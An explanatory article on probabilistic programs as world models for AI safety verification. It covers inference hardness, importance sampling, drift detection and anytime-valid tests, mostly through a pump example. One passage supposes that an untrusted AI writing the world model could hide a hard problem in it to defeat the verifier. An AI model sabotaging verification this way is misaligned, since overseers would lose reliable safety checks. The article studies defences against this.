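# Probabilistic programs as models of the real world: scaling, validation over time, and adversaries

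## What a probabilistic program is and what a guarantee built on one says

A probabilistic program is a statistical model written as computer code. Its author describes how some part of the world produces data, including the steps that happen by chance, and supplies observed data. A general-purpose algorithm then infers the unknown quantities in the code from those data. Researchers have modelled epidemics, particle collisions and human reasoning in this way. Several AI safety researchers have since proposed using such programs as the description of the world against which a checker would test an AI system's actions. The proposal raises questions about whether the programs can scale, stay accurate as the world changes, and withstand deliberate attack.

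Probabilistic programs have two characteristic instructions. *Sample* draws a random value from a probability distribution, and *observe* ties a random quantity to a value that someone has seen. Nearly every programming language can sample, because it has a random-number generator. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) points out that most languages lack a way to observe, along with software that works out what the observation implies.

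### A pump that has not failed yet

Suppose that a pump fails on any given day with probability p, the same every day, and that nobody knows p. An engineer with no other information starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The pump then runs for 100 days without a failure. As a program:

```
p = sample(Uniform(0, 1))              # daily chance of failure
repeat 100 times:
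    observe(Bernoulli(p), no_failure)  # one failure-free day
return p
```

Uniform(0, 1) spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1, and Bernoulli(p) is a single draw that fails with probability p and succeeds otherwise.

The engineer's starting distribution over p is the *prior*. Its density here is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. For any particular p, the probability of 100 failure-free days in a row is (1 − p)^100, which is the *likelihood* of the data. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data, the *marginal likelihood*:

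∫₀¹ (1 − p)^100 dp = 1/101

So before the pump ran at all, this model put the chance of a spotless 100 days at just under 1%. Bayes' rule now multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the marginal likelihood. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over p once the engineer has taken the data into account:

(1 − p)^100 ÷ (1/101) = 101 (1 − p)^100

This curve is the Beta(1, 101) distribution, which is highest at zero and falls quickly. The posterior probability that p exceeds 5% is 0.95^101, or about 0.6%. The probability that p exceeds 1% is still 0.99^101, or about 36%, so the pump could easily still be mediocre after a hundred clean days. *Inference* means getting from the program and data to the posterior, whether a person does it exactly or a computer does it approximately.

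Practical questions become averages over the posterior. The probability of a failure on day 101 is the average of p, which is 1/102. The probability of 30 further days without a failure is the average of (1 − p)^30:

∫₀¹ 101 (1 − p)^130 dp = 101/131 ≈ 0.77

Treating 1/102 as the known failure rate gives (101/102)^30, about 0.74. The correct figure is a little higher because each further clean day is also evidence that the pump is reliable.

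The engineer could reach the same answers without calculus. In *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton demonstrates the crudest method on an opinion poll that came out 51 to 49. He runs the model millions of times, discards every run that does not reproduce the poll, and finds that the leading side wins in 58% of the remaining runs. For the pump, about one run in 101 would survive, and this fraction is the marginal likelihood. A million runs would therefore leave roughly 9,900 values of p from the posterior. The method works for any program that one can run, but it becomes impractical when the data are so detailed that almost no run reproduces them. The pump's integral has an exact solution only because the prior and data match in a convenient way, called conjugacy; van de Meent and colleagues warn that such integrals are in general intractable.

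### What code adds to a formula

Writing the pump model as code adds nothing, and van de Meent and colleagues concede that the program for a nearly identical model, of a biased coin, is longer than the formula. Their better example is the Captcha, the distorted string of letters that websites use to keep out bots. Hardly anyone could write down a formula for the joint distribution of strings and images, but a programmer can write code that picks a random string and renders it with noise. Conditioning that code on a real image gives a posterior over strings. For one noisy image, the posterior rightly gave weight to both "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", because the noise had made the B and the R almost impossible to tell apart. In science and engineering, somebody has often written the simulator already, as with the software that simulates collisions and detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, so most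 of the modelling work is already done.

A probabilistic program can also leave open how many unknowns there are. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for worlds in which nobody knows the number of objects or which observation belongs to which object. Ferris's class presentation on the language, also titled *BLOG*, gives the example of an urn that holds an unknown number of blue and green balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. The unknowns are how many balls the urn holds and whether the same ball was drawn twice. The same problem arises, with higher stakes, in tracking an unknown number of aircraft.

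The language Church followed in 2008. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012), the online edition of the original paper, describes how the language can express any random process a computer can carry out, with inference methods that need no new code for each new model. Parts of a Church program combine freely. Memoization gives objects lasting properties. If a programmer memoizes a function `failure_rate(pump)`, the program draws a rate the first time it needs one for a given pump and reuses that rate from then on. The same few lines work for ten pumps or an unknown number.

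Statisticians had their own languages. BUGS was in use by 1995, and Stan succeeded it in the 2010s. Both are for models with a fixed, finite set of unknowns. Pyro and Gen, whose papers date from 2019, build on general-purpose tools, Pyro on the neural-network library PyTorch and Gen on the programming language Julia. Users of both can combine hand-written code with components that learn from data.

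If every loop in a program has a fixed length, software can unroll the program in advance into a finite network of variables, which many well-understood algorithms can handle. If a program can call itself without limit, no such network exists, and the software has to explore the model by running it repeatedly. In *Probabilistic Safety Programs*, Kapoor, Dey and Shah (2016) deliberately allowed only fixed loops and no if-then branches. Each run of one of their programs draws a possible world, such as the position and speed of another car or the charge left in a drone's battery, and checks step by step whether a proposed route stays safe in it. The restrictions let them compute the probability that the program returns "true" in under 0.003 seconds on average for routes of 300 steps. As long as the safety condition contains no negations, their approximation errs on the low side, so its mistakes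 are rejections of safe routes, which happened in fewer than 4% of cases.

### World model, specification, verifier

Kapoor and colleagues put the uncertain environment and the safety condition into one program. The best-known proposal for using such models in AI safety keeps them apart. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors, define a family of approaches with these components:

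- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative assurance, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the evidence sometimes does not justify any single distribution (Knightian uncertainty), and the modeller then keeps every distribution that remains defensible. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system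 qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

Suppose an AI scheduler decides how many days, n, the pump should run before its next inspection. The world model is the pump program after its 100 clean days, and the specification allows at most a 10% chance of a failure before the inspection. The verifier only has to calculate the probability of a failure within n days, which is n/(101 + n). It accepts a plan of 11 days, where the probability is 9.8%, and rejects 12 days, where it is 10.6%. This check doesn't depend on how the scheduler chose its plan. Dalrymple and colleagues count that as an advantage, because the AI system can stay opaque as long as the verifier can establish that its output is safe.

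With only a clean record to go on, the engineer would need 2,969 failure-free days, more than eight years, to promise a tighter limit of at most a 1% chance of failure over 30 days. This is one reason to want a world model that includes more than a count of past successes, such as the physics of seals and bearings.

The verifier's result is a *model-relative guarantee*: if the pump program is right, the chance of a failure within 11 days is 9.8%. Dalrymple and colleagues account for possible errors in the world model by assuming that it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. If ε is 0.1% a day, that bound is 97% over 30 days and 69% over a year. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from evidence outside the model.

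The paper sorts world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, regardless of how likely it is to succeed.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
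| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. They place programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and models learned from data by approximate Bayesian inference at level 2, or at 4 if they pass additional checks. The level for hand-written models looks too high. The pump program is hand-written and readable, but nobody has derived its constant daily failure probability from physics, so by the paper's own wording it belongs at level 3 at best. The same would be true of much everyday engineering code.

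Writing world models by hand has worked for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars in known or controllable settings, but the paper acknowledges that it may not work for systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or ecosystems. Staton calls probabilistic languages "one good candidate" for world models and then asks, "Who writes it?" His example comes from Scenic, a language for driving scenarios. A vehicle brakes when a pedestrian comes closer than a threshold drawn at random between 4 and 7, and the braking strength also varies at random. This rule takes a few lines, but a model of a city needs a great many such rules, including rules for what people do. For people, the paper suggests *nondeterminism*: the modeller lists the things a person might do without attaching probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system stays safe whichever one happens. One system can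 also combine a stronger model of its own sensors with a weaker model of the people around it.

### Three ways for the pump to go wrong

Suppose first that a water company runs thousands of pumps, and that when one fails its neighbours take over its load. The program grows by only a loop over pumps and a line that raises a pump's failure probability while a neighbour is down, but the inference problem becomes far larger. Each pump is either running or not, so 1,000 pumps have 2^1000 possible combinations, a number with 302 digits, and because the pumps are linked, the engineer can't treat each one separately. The problem of *scaling* is whether any algorithm can answer questions about such a network in useful time, and with what error.

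Suppose the single pump wears, so that its true daily failure probability is 0.1% for the first 100 days and then jumps to 5% when a seal gives out. The probability of no failures in those 100 days was about 90%. After such a record, the program still returns a 77% chance of 30 more days without a failure, but the true chance is now 0.95^30, about 21%. No single value of p describes this pump, so the model is *misspecified*, meaning that the program cannot express the true process. A change over time in the process behind the data is called *drift*. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars, for which a million safe test miles may stop being a guide if human drivers become more aggressive around them. They also argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume drift will happen. They propose watching the running system for signs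 that the world model is wrong and handing over to a trustworthy backup when those signs appear, which requires a test that can detect a bad model in time.

Finally, suppose a saboteur can choose the load, and the pump always fails at one unusual load and never at any other. That load turns up by chance on one day in a thousand, so a hundred days without a failure are again about 90% likely. If the saboteur sets that load tomorrow, the pump will certainly fail. The figure of 1/102 was an average over loads that occurred by chance, so it does not apply to a *chosen input*. The modeller could treat the load as nondeterministic and demand a guarantee for every load, but the 100 days contain no information about loads that never occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against relying on tests alone. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around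 its safeguards within a day.

The evidence on these questions comes from theorems, measurements and experiments. One theorem is that 100 clean days imply a 30-day survival probability of 101/131. No experiment could overturn it, but it doesn't establish whether any real pump has a constant p. Broader theorems can rule out a fast algorithm for a whole class of models, or prove a bound against every possible opponent, but always under stated assumptions. A measurement, such as the 0.003 seconds that Kapoor and colleagues report, shows what one method achieved on particular models and a particular machine, and it goes out of date. Experiments can show that a failure is possible and what causes it. An engineer who raises the load on a test pump until it breaks learns that load matters, but not how often a saboteur will attack.

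Field records show how a deployed model's predictions compared with what later happened, so they can reveal kinds of drift that nobody thought to simulate. But they contain few of the rare disasters that a safety guarantee is mostly about, and past attackers may have been less capable than future ones. For systems not yet built, the evidence is mainly expert argument, and experts disagree about both the framework and the programme that ARIA, a British government research agency, has built around it.

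## Theory: how hard probabilistic inference is

Inference can be easy even in a network with 2^1000 possible states, like the water company's. If no pump affected any other, an engineer could calculate the probability for each pump separately and multiply the results. If the pumps were in a line and each affected only the next, a computer could go through them once, tracking only the probability that the current pump is running, and finish in about a thousand small steps. The hardness results apply to models without such shortcuts.

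### Inference as counting

Most of the theory concerns Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of a few earlier variables. The unrolled form of a fixed-loop program is such a network if every choice in it has finitely many outcomes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any of them. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, gives the essential reason, which is that a network can encode any logical formula. A short program shows how:

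```
a = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))
b = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))
c = sample(Bernoulli(1/2))
return (a or b or c) and not (a and b)
```

The three coins have eight equally likely outcomes. The formula is false when all three are false and in the two cases where a and b are both true, so it is true in five cases and the program returns "true" with probability 5/8. Multiplying that probability by 2^3 gives the number of satisfying assignments, and the same works for n variables with 2^n. Translating a formula into a network takes little computation, because the network needs only one extra variable for each "and", "or" and "not", with a table of at most four rows. So an algorithm that quickly found exact probabilities in every network would also quickly count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

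Counting solutions is probably much harder than finding one. These counting problems belong to a class called #P, and Huggins notes that a fast method for the hardest problems in #P would also solve a whole hierarchy of problems beyond NP. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that counting stays intractable even for formulas without negations and for formulas made only of rules such as "if A and B, then C". According to Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, inference also stays hard when variables have few values or when there are no observations.

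Exact inference is easier when the network is less tangled. The usual measure is *treewidth*, roughly the number of variables that an algorithm must track jointly as it sweeps through the network. A line of pumps has treewidth 1. A square grid of 30 by 30 pumps, each affecting its neighbours, has a treewidth of about 30, so the sweep needs a table of around 2^30 entries, or a billion. For a grid of 100 by 100, the table would have about 10^30 entries, although 10,000 pumps in a line would be easy to handle. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter showed the importance of treewidth in 1988, and *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes it as a determining factor in how much computation the exact algorithms developed since then need. Kwisthout and de Campos add that this dependence is probably unavoidable, because if satisfiability takes exponential time, as most researchers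 expect, every exact inference algorithm needs time nearly exponential in the treewidth.

### Approximate answers

A verifier rarely needs an exact probability. If the question involves no observations, the verifier can easily get a good approximation by running the program many times and counting how often the event occurs. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the model is.

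Observations change this. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that approximating a conditional probability in any sense is NP-hard, even with a single observation. The following program shows why. It sets the n variables of a logical formula by fair coin flips and, independently, sets off an alarm with probability 2^(−2n), for instance when 2n more coins all land heads. It then observes only that the formula is true or the alarm went off. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the alarm must have gone off, so its posterior probability is 1. If at least one does, the formula is true with probability at least 2^(−n), so the alarm's posterior probability is at most 2^(−n). Even an estimate that is off by 0.4 therefore shows whether a formula with three or more variables has a solution. Huggins notes that randomised algorithms do not avoid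 this difficulty unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

The construction depends on logical certainties, since a formula is either true or false once its variables have values. Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. It requires, as Huggins explains, that changing a variable's parents never makes any of the variable's values too many times more likely. A pump that fails on 1% of days normally and on 3% when its neighbour is down easily meets this condition, but an interlock that always shuts the pump when a valve closes violates it, so the problem here is determinism rather than small probabilities. However, the condition must protect less against hard inference as evidence accumulates, because fifty observations that each favour one state of the world by a factor of two together favour it by a factor of 2^50, which is certainty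 for practical purposes.

Rare events are hard to estimate even without observations. If a specification allows harm with a probability of one in a million, an estimate accurate to one percentage point is useless, and estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value by counting runs takes about 100 million runs. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the number of runs required depends on the probability being estimated, and that even deciding whether this number is finite is NP-hard.

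In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) argue that only one way of loosening the question provably makes it easier, which is to accept an answer that, with high probability, is within a chosen percentage of the truth. Even then the algorithm needs a subroutine that solves satisfiability problems. Such subroutines exist and are often fast on formulas from engineering, but their speed isn't guaranteed. Huggins, following Roth, treats this kind of approximation as being as hard as exact counting, which seems too pessimistic given the later result. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi also propose a compromise that suits a verifier. For the pump's limit of 10%, the verifier could accept every plan with a failure probability below 9%, reject every plan above 11%, and leave the result open in between.

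### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Inference in a finite model is always computable, since a computer with enough time could list every state. Languages like Church also allow real numbers and unlimited recursion, which can make inference uncomputable. *On the computability of conditional probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a model that a computer can easily sample from but whose posterior no algorithm can compute.

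Their model first picks a computer program at random from a numbered list of all programs. It then produces an endless string of binary digits, which are fair coin flips except that if the chosen program halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling is straightforward, because a computer can generate digit k by running the chosen program for k steps. Suppose that someone observes the whole string and wants to infer which program the model picked. The string supports a program that halts either 4/3 or 2/3 times as strongly as one that never halts, depending on the digit at the step where it halts. One could therefore use a reasonably accurate posterior to determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved in 1936 no algorithm can do in general.

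The construction requires an observation with infinitely many exact digits. Ackerman and colleagues prove that the posterior is computable if the measurement contains independent noise with a sufficiently smooth, bounded and computable density. Physical instruments generally have roughly this kind of noise, so the noncomputability result is not much of an obstacle to modelling pumps or aircraft. It does show that no algorithm, however slow, can perform inference for every probabilistic program.

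Programs that may run forever raise another difficulty. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, proved that an algorithm can approximate a program's average outcome from below but not, in general, from above. To get a lower bound, the algorithm follows every branch for k steps, adds up the results of the branches that have finished, and repeats with a larger k. This gives no upper bound, because the unfinished branches might still add any amount. A safety check needs the upper bound, since a lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a plan is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

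The difficulty disappears if the program is certain to finish. The probability of harm is then one minus the probability of no harm, and the same procedure approximates the probability of no harm from below. But deciding whether a probabilistic program finishes with probability 1 is harder than the ordinary halting problem. Kaminski and Katoen showed that even a hypothetical machine that could answer every halting question could not decide it in general. Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja (2018) extended the analysis to variances and covariances in *On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs*. A modeller can avoid these problems by using only loops with a fixed number of iterations, and for a safety model that restriction is usually worth accepting.

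### What importance sampling costs

*Importance sampling* is the simplest improvement on running a program and discarding the runs that do not fit the data. The algorithm draws values from an easily sampled distribution, the *proposal*, and weights each one by its density under the distribution of interest, the *target*, divided by its density under the proposal. Weighted averages of the draws then estimate averages over the target. In a probabilistic program, the target is the posterior and the simplest proposal is the prior, which makes the weight proportional to the likelihood. For the pump with 100 clean days, the algorithm draws p uniformly and weights it by (1 − p)^100.

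The cost depends on how far apart the two distributions are, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from proposal to target:

D(target ‖ proposal) = average of ln(target density ÷ proposal density), over draws from the target

The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For the pump, the divergence is ln 101 − 100/101, or about 3.6 nats.

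Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under common conditions roughly e^D samples are both necessary and sufficient. Draws from the target typically have a density ratio near e^D, so they come from a region that has only about e^(−D) of the proposal's probability. The algorithm probably won't sample that region until it has drawn about e^D samples. For the pump, D is about 3.6, so e^D is only about 38.

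More precisely, let L be the divergence and ρ the density ratio. With e^(L+t) samples, the expected error in estimating the average of a function f is at most

‖f‖ × ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(ln ρ > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f, and P is the probability under the target. With e^(L−t) samples, the estimate of even the trivial average of the constant 1 probably comes out too low. Both halves are informative only if ln ρ stays fairly close to its average L. The theorem therefore fixes the exponent and leaves a band of uncertainty around the sample size, for which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) supplies a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

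The divergences of independent objects add, so the sample sizes they require multiply. Suppose the evidence about each object contributes 2 nats of divergence. One object then needs about e^2, or 7, samples. Ten objects proposed together need e^20, or about 485 million, which takes eight minutes at a million samples a second. Twenty objects need e^40, or about 2.4 × 10^17, which takes about 7,500 years at the same rate. More precise sensors also increase the required sample size. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how the required sample size behaves as the observation noise shrinks or the number of dimensions grows. As a rough guide, a sensor that is ten times as precise rules out nine tenths of the prior draws that previously fit, so ten such sensors on ten separate quantities multiply the required sample size by 10^10.

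The calculation also shows how much a good proposal can reduce the number of trials needed. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10^(−17). (Chatterjee and Diaconis print a figure near 10^(−45), which must be an error, because even one particular sequence of 100 flips has probability 8 × 10^(−31).) Direct simulation would need about 10^17 trials to produce this result once. If the algorithm instead flips a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and uses weights to correct for the bias, 500 trials are enough to estimate the probability to within about 10%. To do the same for a rare failure of a real system, though, someone first has to know which way to bias the simulation.

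It is also hard to tell when the algorithm has drawn enough samples. A common check estimates the variance from the samples themselves, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that it can indicate success at a sample size unrelated to the problem's difficulty. If the samples all miss the important region, the estimated variance may be very small. They prefer to check the largest weight as a share of the total, but they give an example where this fails too. If a million scenarios are equally likely under the proposal and one of them has half of the target's probability, a thousand draws will probably miss that one and all have equal weights, so neither check will reveal the problem.

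### Taking the evidence one piece at a time

Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, can avoid the exponential growth in computation. It starts many partial runs of the program, called particles, and extends them all to the first piece of evidence. It then weights the particles and *resamples* them. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe resampling as a step in which particles with large weights multiply and those with small weights tend to die out. The resulting particles continue to the next piece of evidence.

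In the example above, the first object adds a gap of 2 nats, and resampling then moves the particles towards its plausible states before the second object comes in. So the algorithm handles ten gaps of 2 nats each instead of a single gap of 20 nats. With a thousand particles, ten objects would take 10,000 extensions. Errors from the separate steps accumulate, so twenty objects might need twice as many particles as well as twice as many steps, or about 40,000 extensions, which is still far fewer than 2.4 × 10^17. One could treat independent objects separately without this method, but it also works for many chains of events in which each step depends on the last.

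Sequential Monte Carlo works best when evidence arrives throughout the run instead of only at the end. A ten-digit combination lock that clicks after every correct digit is easy, because after each digit the algorithm discards about nine tenths of the particles and copies the rest. If the only evidence is that the lock finally opened, the algorithm has no basis for selecting among particles during the first nine digits, so it must search 10^10 combinations. The same problem arises when a single meter measures the combined flow of ten pumps, or when a program observes only that a whole formula is true.

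Resampling can also discard particles that later evidence would favor. Suppose one pump in a thousand has an installation fault that shows only on day 100. A thousand particles contain about one with the fault, and repeated resampling will probably have eliminated it before the evidence arrives. A similar problem affects any quantity that the program draws once at the start, such as the pump's p. Resampling copies values of p but never creates new ones, so after many steps only a few distinct values remain. Practitioners add steps that change the surviving values, which works to the extent that those steps can reach values that fit the evidence.

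### Ways around the worst case

A language can restrict its programs to those for which exact inference is manageable. Dice accepts programs with discrete variables and compiles them into decision diagrams, graphs in which identical subproblems share a node. One pass through the diagram then adds up all the probabilities. SPPL also allows continuous quantities if they interact only in limited ways. Neither language accepts the pump program as written, because its continuous p is the parameter of another distribution; the engineer would have to replace p with a finite list of values. The counting argument applies to discrete programs, so some of them must produce enormous diagrams.

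*Probabilistic circuits* are models built directly in a form that allows fast inference. A circuit combines simple distributions through sums, which mix alternatives, and products, which may join only separate groups of variables. Because of that rule, a computer can find the probability of any partial observation in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Inference can still be slow, because some distributions that a short program can express require very large circuits. A circuit learned from data may also be as hard to read as a neural network, which is a drawback if human experts are supposed to audit the world model.

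In languages such as Gen, users can program the inference as well as the model. An engineer who knows that low pressure usually means a worn seal can write a proposal that tries worn seals first. With enough samples, the weights correct for a poor proposal, as long as the proposal gives some probability to everything the target allows. But that may still take e^40 samples, and writing proposals takes expert labour that general-purpose inference was supposed to save.

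*Amortised inference* replaces the expert with a neural network. The software runs the program many times, recording the unknowns and the data they produced, and trains the network to guess the unknowns from the data. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing a proposal by minimising its KL divergence from the target, and standard training of the network minimises this divergence on average over simulated data. If training reduces the divergence from 40 nats to 5, the number of samples needed falls from 2.4 × 10^17 to about 150. But the training data all come from the model itself. Data from a pump that the program cannot describe may look like nothing in the training set, so the network's proposals may be poor when the operator most needs to know that something is wrong.

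### From the worst case to real models

Probabilistic programs may still scale despite these theorems. NP-hardness means that, under the usual assumptions, every algorithm is slow on some models, but engineers may never write those models. Ackerman and colleagues treat the practical success of probabilistic methods as something that needs a theoretical explanation. Large classes of models also satisfy their conditions for computability.

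Useful models have structure that can make inference easier, but the structure needed depends on the algorithm. Low treewidth helps exact methods, the absence of extreme conditional probabilities helps Dagum and Luby's algorithm, and evidence that arrives in stages helps particle filters. A model of an industrial plant could easily lack all three if its pumps share a pressure network, its interlocks are strict, and its meters measure only totals. Measuring running time against network size can also mislead. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (2016) criticises most complexity analysis for assuming flat probability tables, whereas modellers increasingly use richer languages. A loop over a billion pumps takes one line of code, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the unrolled network may still be impractical for the program.

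The argument from structure also depends on the model's author not trying to make inference difficult. If an untrusted AI system writes the world model, it could hide a hard satisfiability problem in it, and the worst case would become relevant again. A time limit protects the verifier, provided that running out of time counts as a rejection. Exact methods work well with this rule because, when a model is too hard, they usually run out of time or memory, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Importance sampling always returns a number on time, but with the wrong proposal that number can miss half of the probability without any warning.

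## Theory: what a stream of observations can show about a model

Even exact inference only works out what a program implies, and the program may describe the pump badly. An engineer can check this by comparing the program's predictions with what the pump does. This can discredit a bad model within weeks, but a match is much weaker evidence that a model is right, especially about rare failures or when the model's supplier wants it to pass.

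### Predictive checks

In a *predictive check*, the engineer uses the program to simulate many records and checks whether the real record would look out of place among them. George Box drew the unknowns for these simulations from the prior, while Donald Rubin and Andrew Gelman drew them from the posterior.

Box's version is of little use for the pump program. The program's uniform prior gives every number of failures in 100 days, from 0 to 100, the same probability of 1/101, so no number could count as surprising.

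For the posterior version, suppose the pump runs for 100 days without a failure, a seal gives out, and the pump fails five times in the next 100 days. The posterior mean of p is 6/202, or about 3%, so imaginary 200-day records contain about six failures on average. The real total of five fits well, but the timing does not. If p is constant, the five failures are equally likely to fall on any five days, and all five land in the second half of the record only 3% of the time.

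The result therefore depends on which feature the engineer checks, and an engineer who has not thought of wear may look only at the total. If the engineer checks many features, about one in twenty will look unusual at the 5% level even if the program is right. The posterior version is also lenient because the engineer uses the same data to estimate p and to judge the fit. A mismatch may come from faulty inference software rather than a faulty model.

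### Scoring successive forecasts

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a model by comparing each of its successive forecasts with the outcome that followed. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) defines a *prequential* test as one that uses only the observed data and the forecasts issued along the way. Judging a model this way avoids the leniency of posterior checks, because each forecast is made before its outcome is observed.

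The pump program starts by giving a quiet day a probability of 1/2. After one quiet day it gives the next a probability of 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Over 100 quiet days the forecasts multiply to

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 100/101 = 1/101

which is the program's marginal likelihood. So the marginal likelihood already sums up how well a model would have forecast its data in order.

A *scoring rule* converts a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the pump's true failure rate is 5% a day, the expected daily penalty is 0.199 for a forecast of 5% and 0.240 for a forecast of 1%. The difference, 0.041, is the KL divergence from the forecast to the truth. A rule is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability. The log score is proper. The distance between the forecast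 and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) is not, because when the true rate is 5%, a forecast of 0% minimises the expected distance. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) describes the log score as the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the observed outcome.

*Calibration* is a weaker requirement. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the days with a forecast of 3%, the pump fails on about 3%, and likewise for every other figure. Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasts from the true process eventually become calibrated, but so do many uninformative ones. Suppose the pump fails on 1% of light-load days and 5% of heavy-load days, and the two kinds are equally common. A forecast of 3% every day is calibrated, but it doesn't help decide when to switch the pump off.

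### Betting against a model

Suppose the engineer's model now has a fixed failure probability of 1% a day, but wear has raised the true figure to 5%. The engineer keeps a running score, starting at 1. Each day she multiplies it by the probability of that day's outcome under a 5% rate, divided by its probability under the model. A failure multiplies the score by 0.05/0.01, which is 5, and a day without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

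If the model is right, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has this property is a *test martingale*. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, interpret it as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at the odds that the model implies. If the gambler gets rich, the odds were probably wrong.

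Jean Ville proved in 1939 an upper bound on the probability of this when the model is right. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the score reaches some level c. Stopping a fair game early doesn't make it favourable, so the expected score at any later date is still 1. The runs that reached c contribute at least c times their probability to that average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. The probability of ever reaching c is therefore at most 1/c. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with c = 2, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

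An alarm at a score of 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the engineer watches and however often she looks. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone repeats it daily and stops at the first striking result. With five failures in 100 days, the score is

5⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62

which is well above 20.

When the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0413 a day, the same KL divergence that separated the two log scores. At that rate it would reach ln 20 in about 73 days, after three or four failures. The mean delay is longer because the score can cross 20 only on a failure, which multiplies it by five and usually carries it well past 20. Allowing for this overshoot, the mean delay is about 88 days, with an average of 4.4 failures, and half of the alarms come within 66 days. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe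 anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that people often treat overshoot as a second-order effect, but here the jumps are large enough for it to matter. Overshoot also lowers the false alarm rate to about 3%, below the guaranteed maximum.

The engineer can have fewer false alarms only by waiting longer. The table gives the rough delay, ignoring overshoot, when she bets on the correct new rate.

| True daily failure rate (model: 1%) | Alarm at 20 (false alarms at most 5%) | Alarm at 1,000 (at most 0.1%) |
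|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 days | 48 days |
| 5% | 73 days | 167 days |
| 2% | 765 days | 1,765 days |

The size of the change affects how long detection takes more than the threshold does. A pump that has become twice as likely to fail can run for two years before the evidence is clear.

The score also depends on which alternative the engineer bets on. If she bets on 5% and the true rate is 2%, the logarithm of the score falls by about 0.008 a day on average, so the alarm will probably never sound even though the model is wrong by a factor of two. She can guard against this by splitting the initial dollar among several alternatives. Putting half of it on 5% delays the alarm by only about 17 days if 5% is correct.

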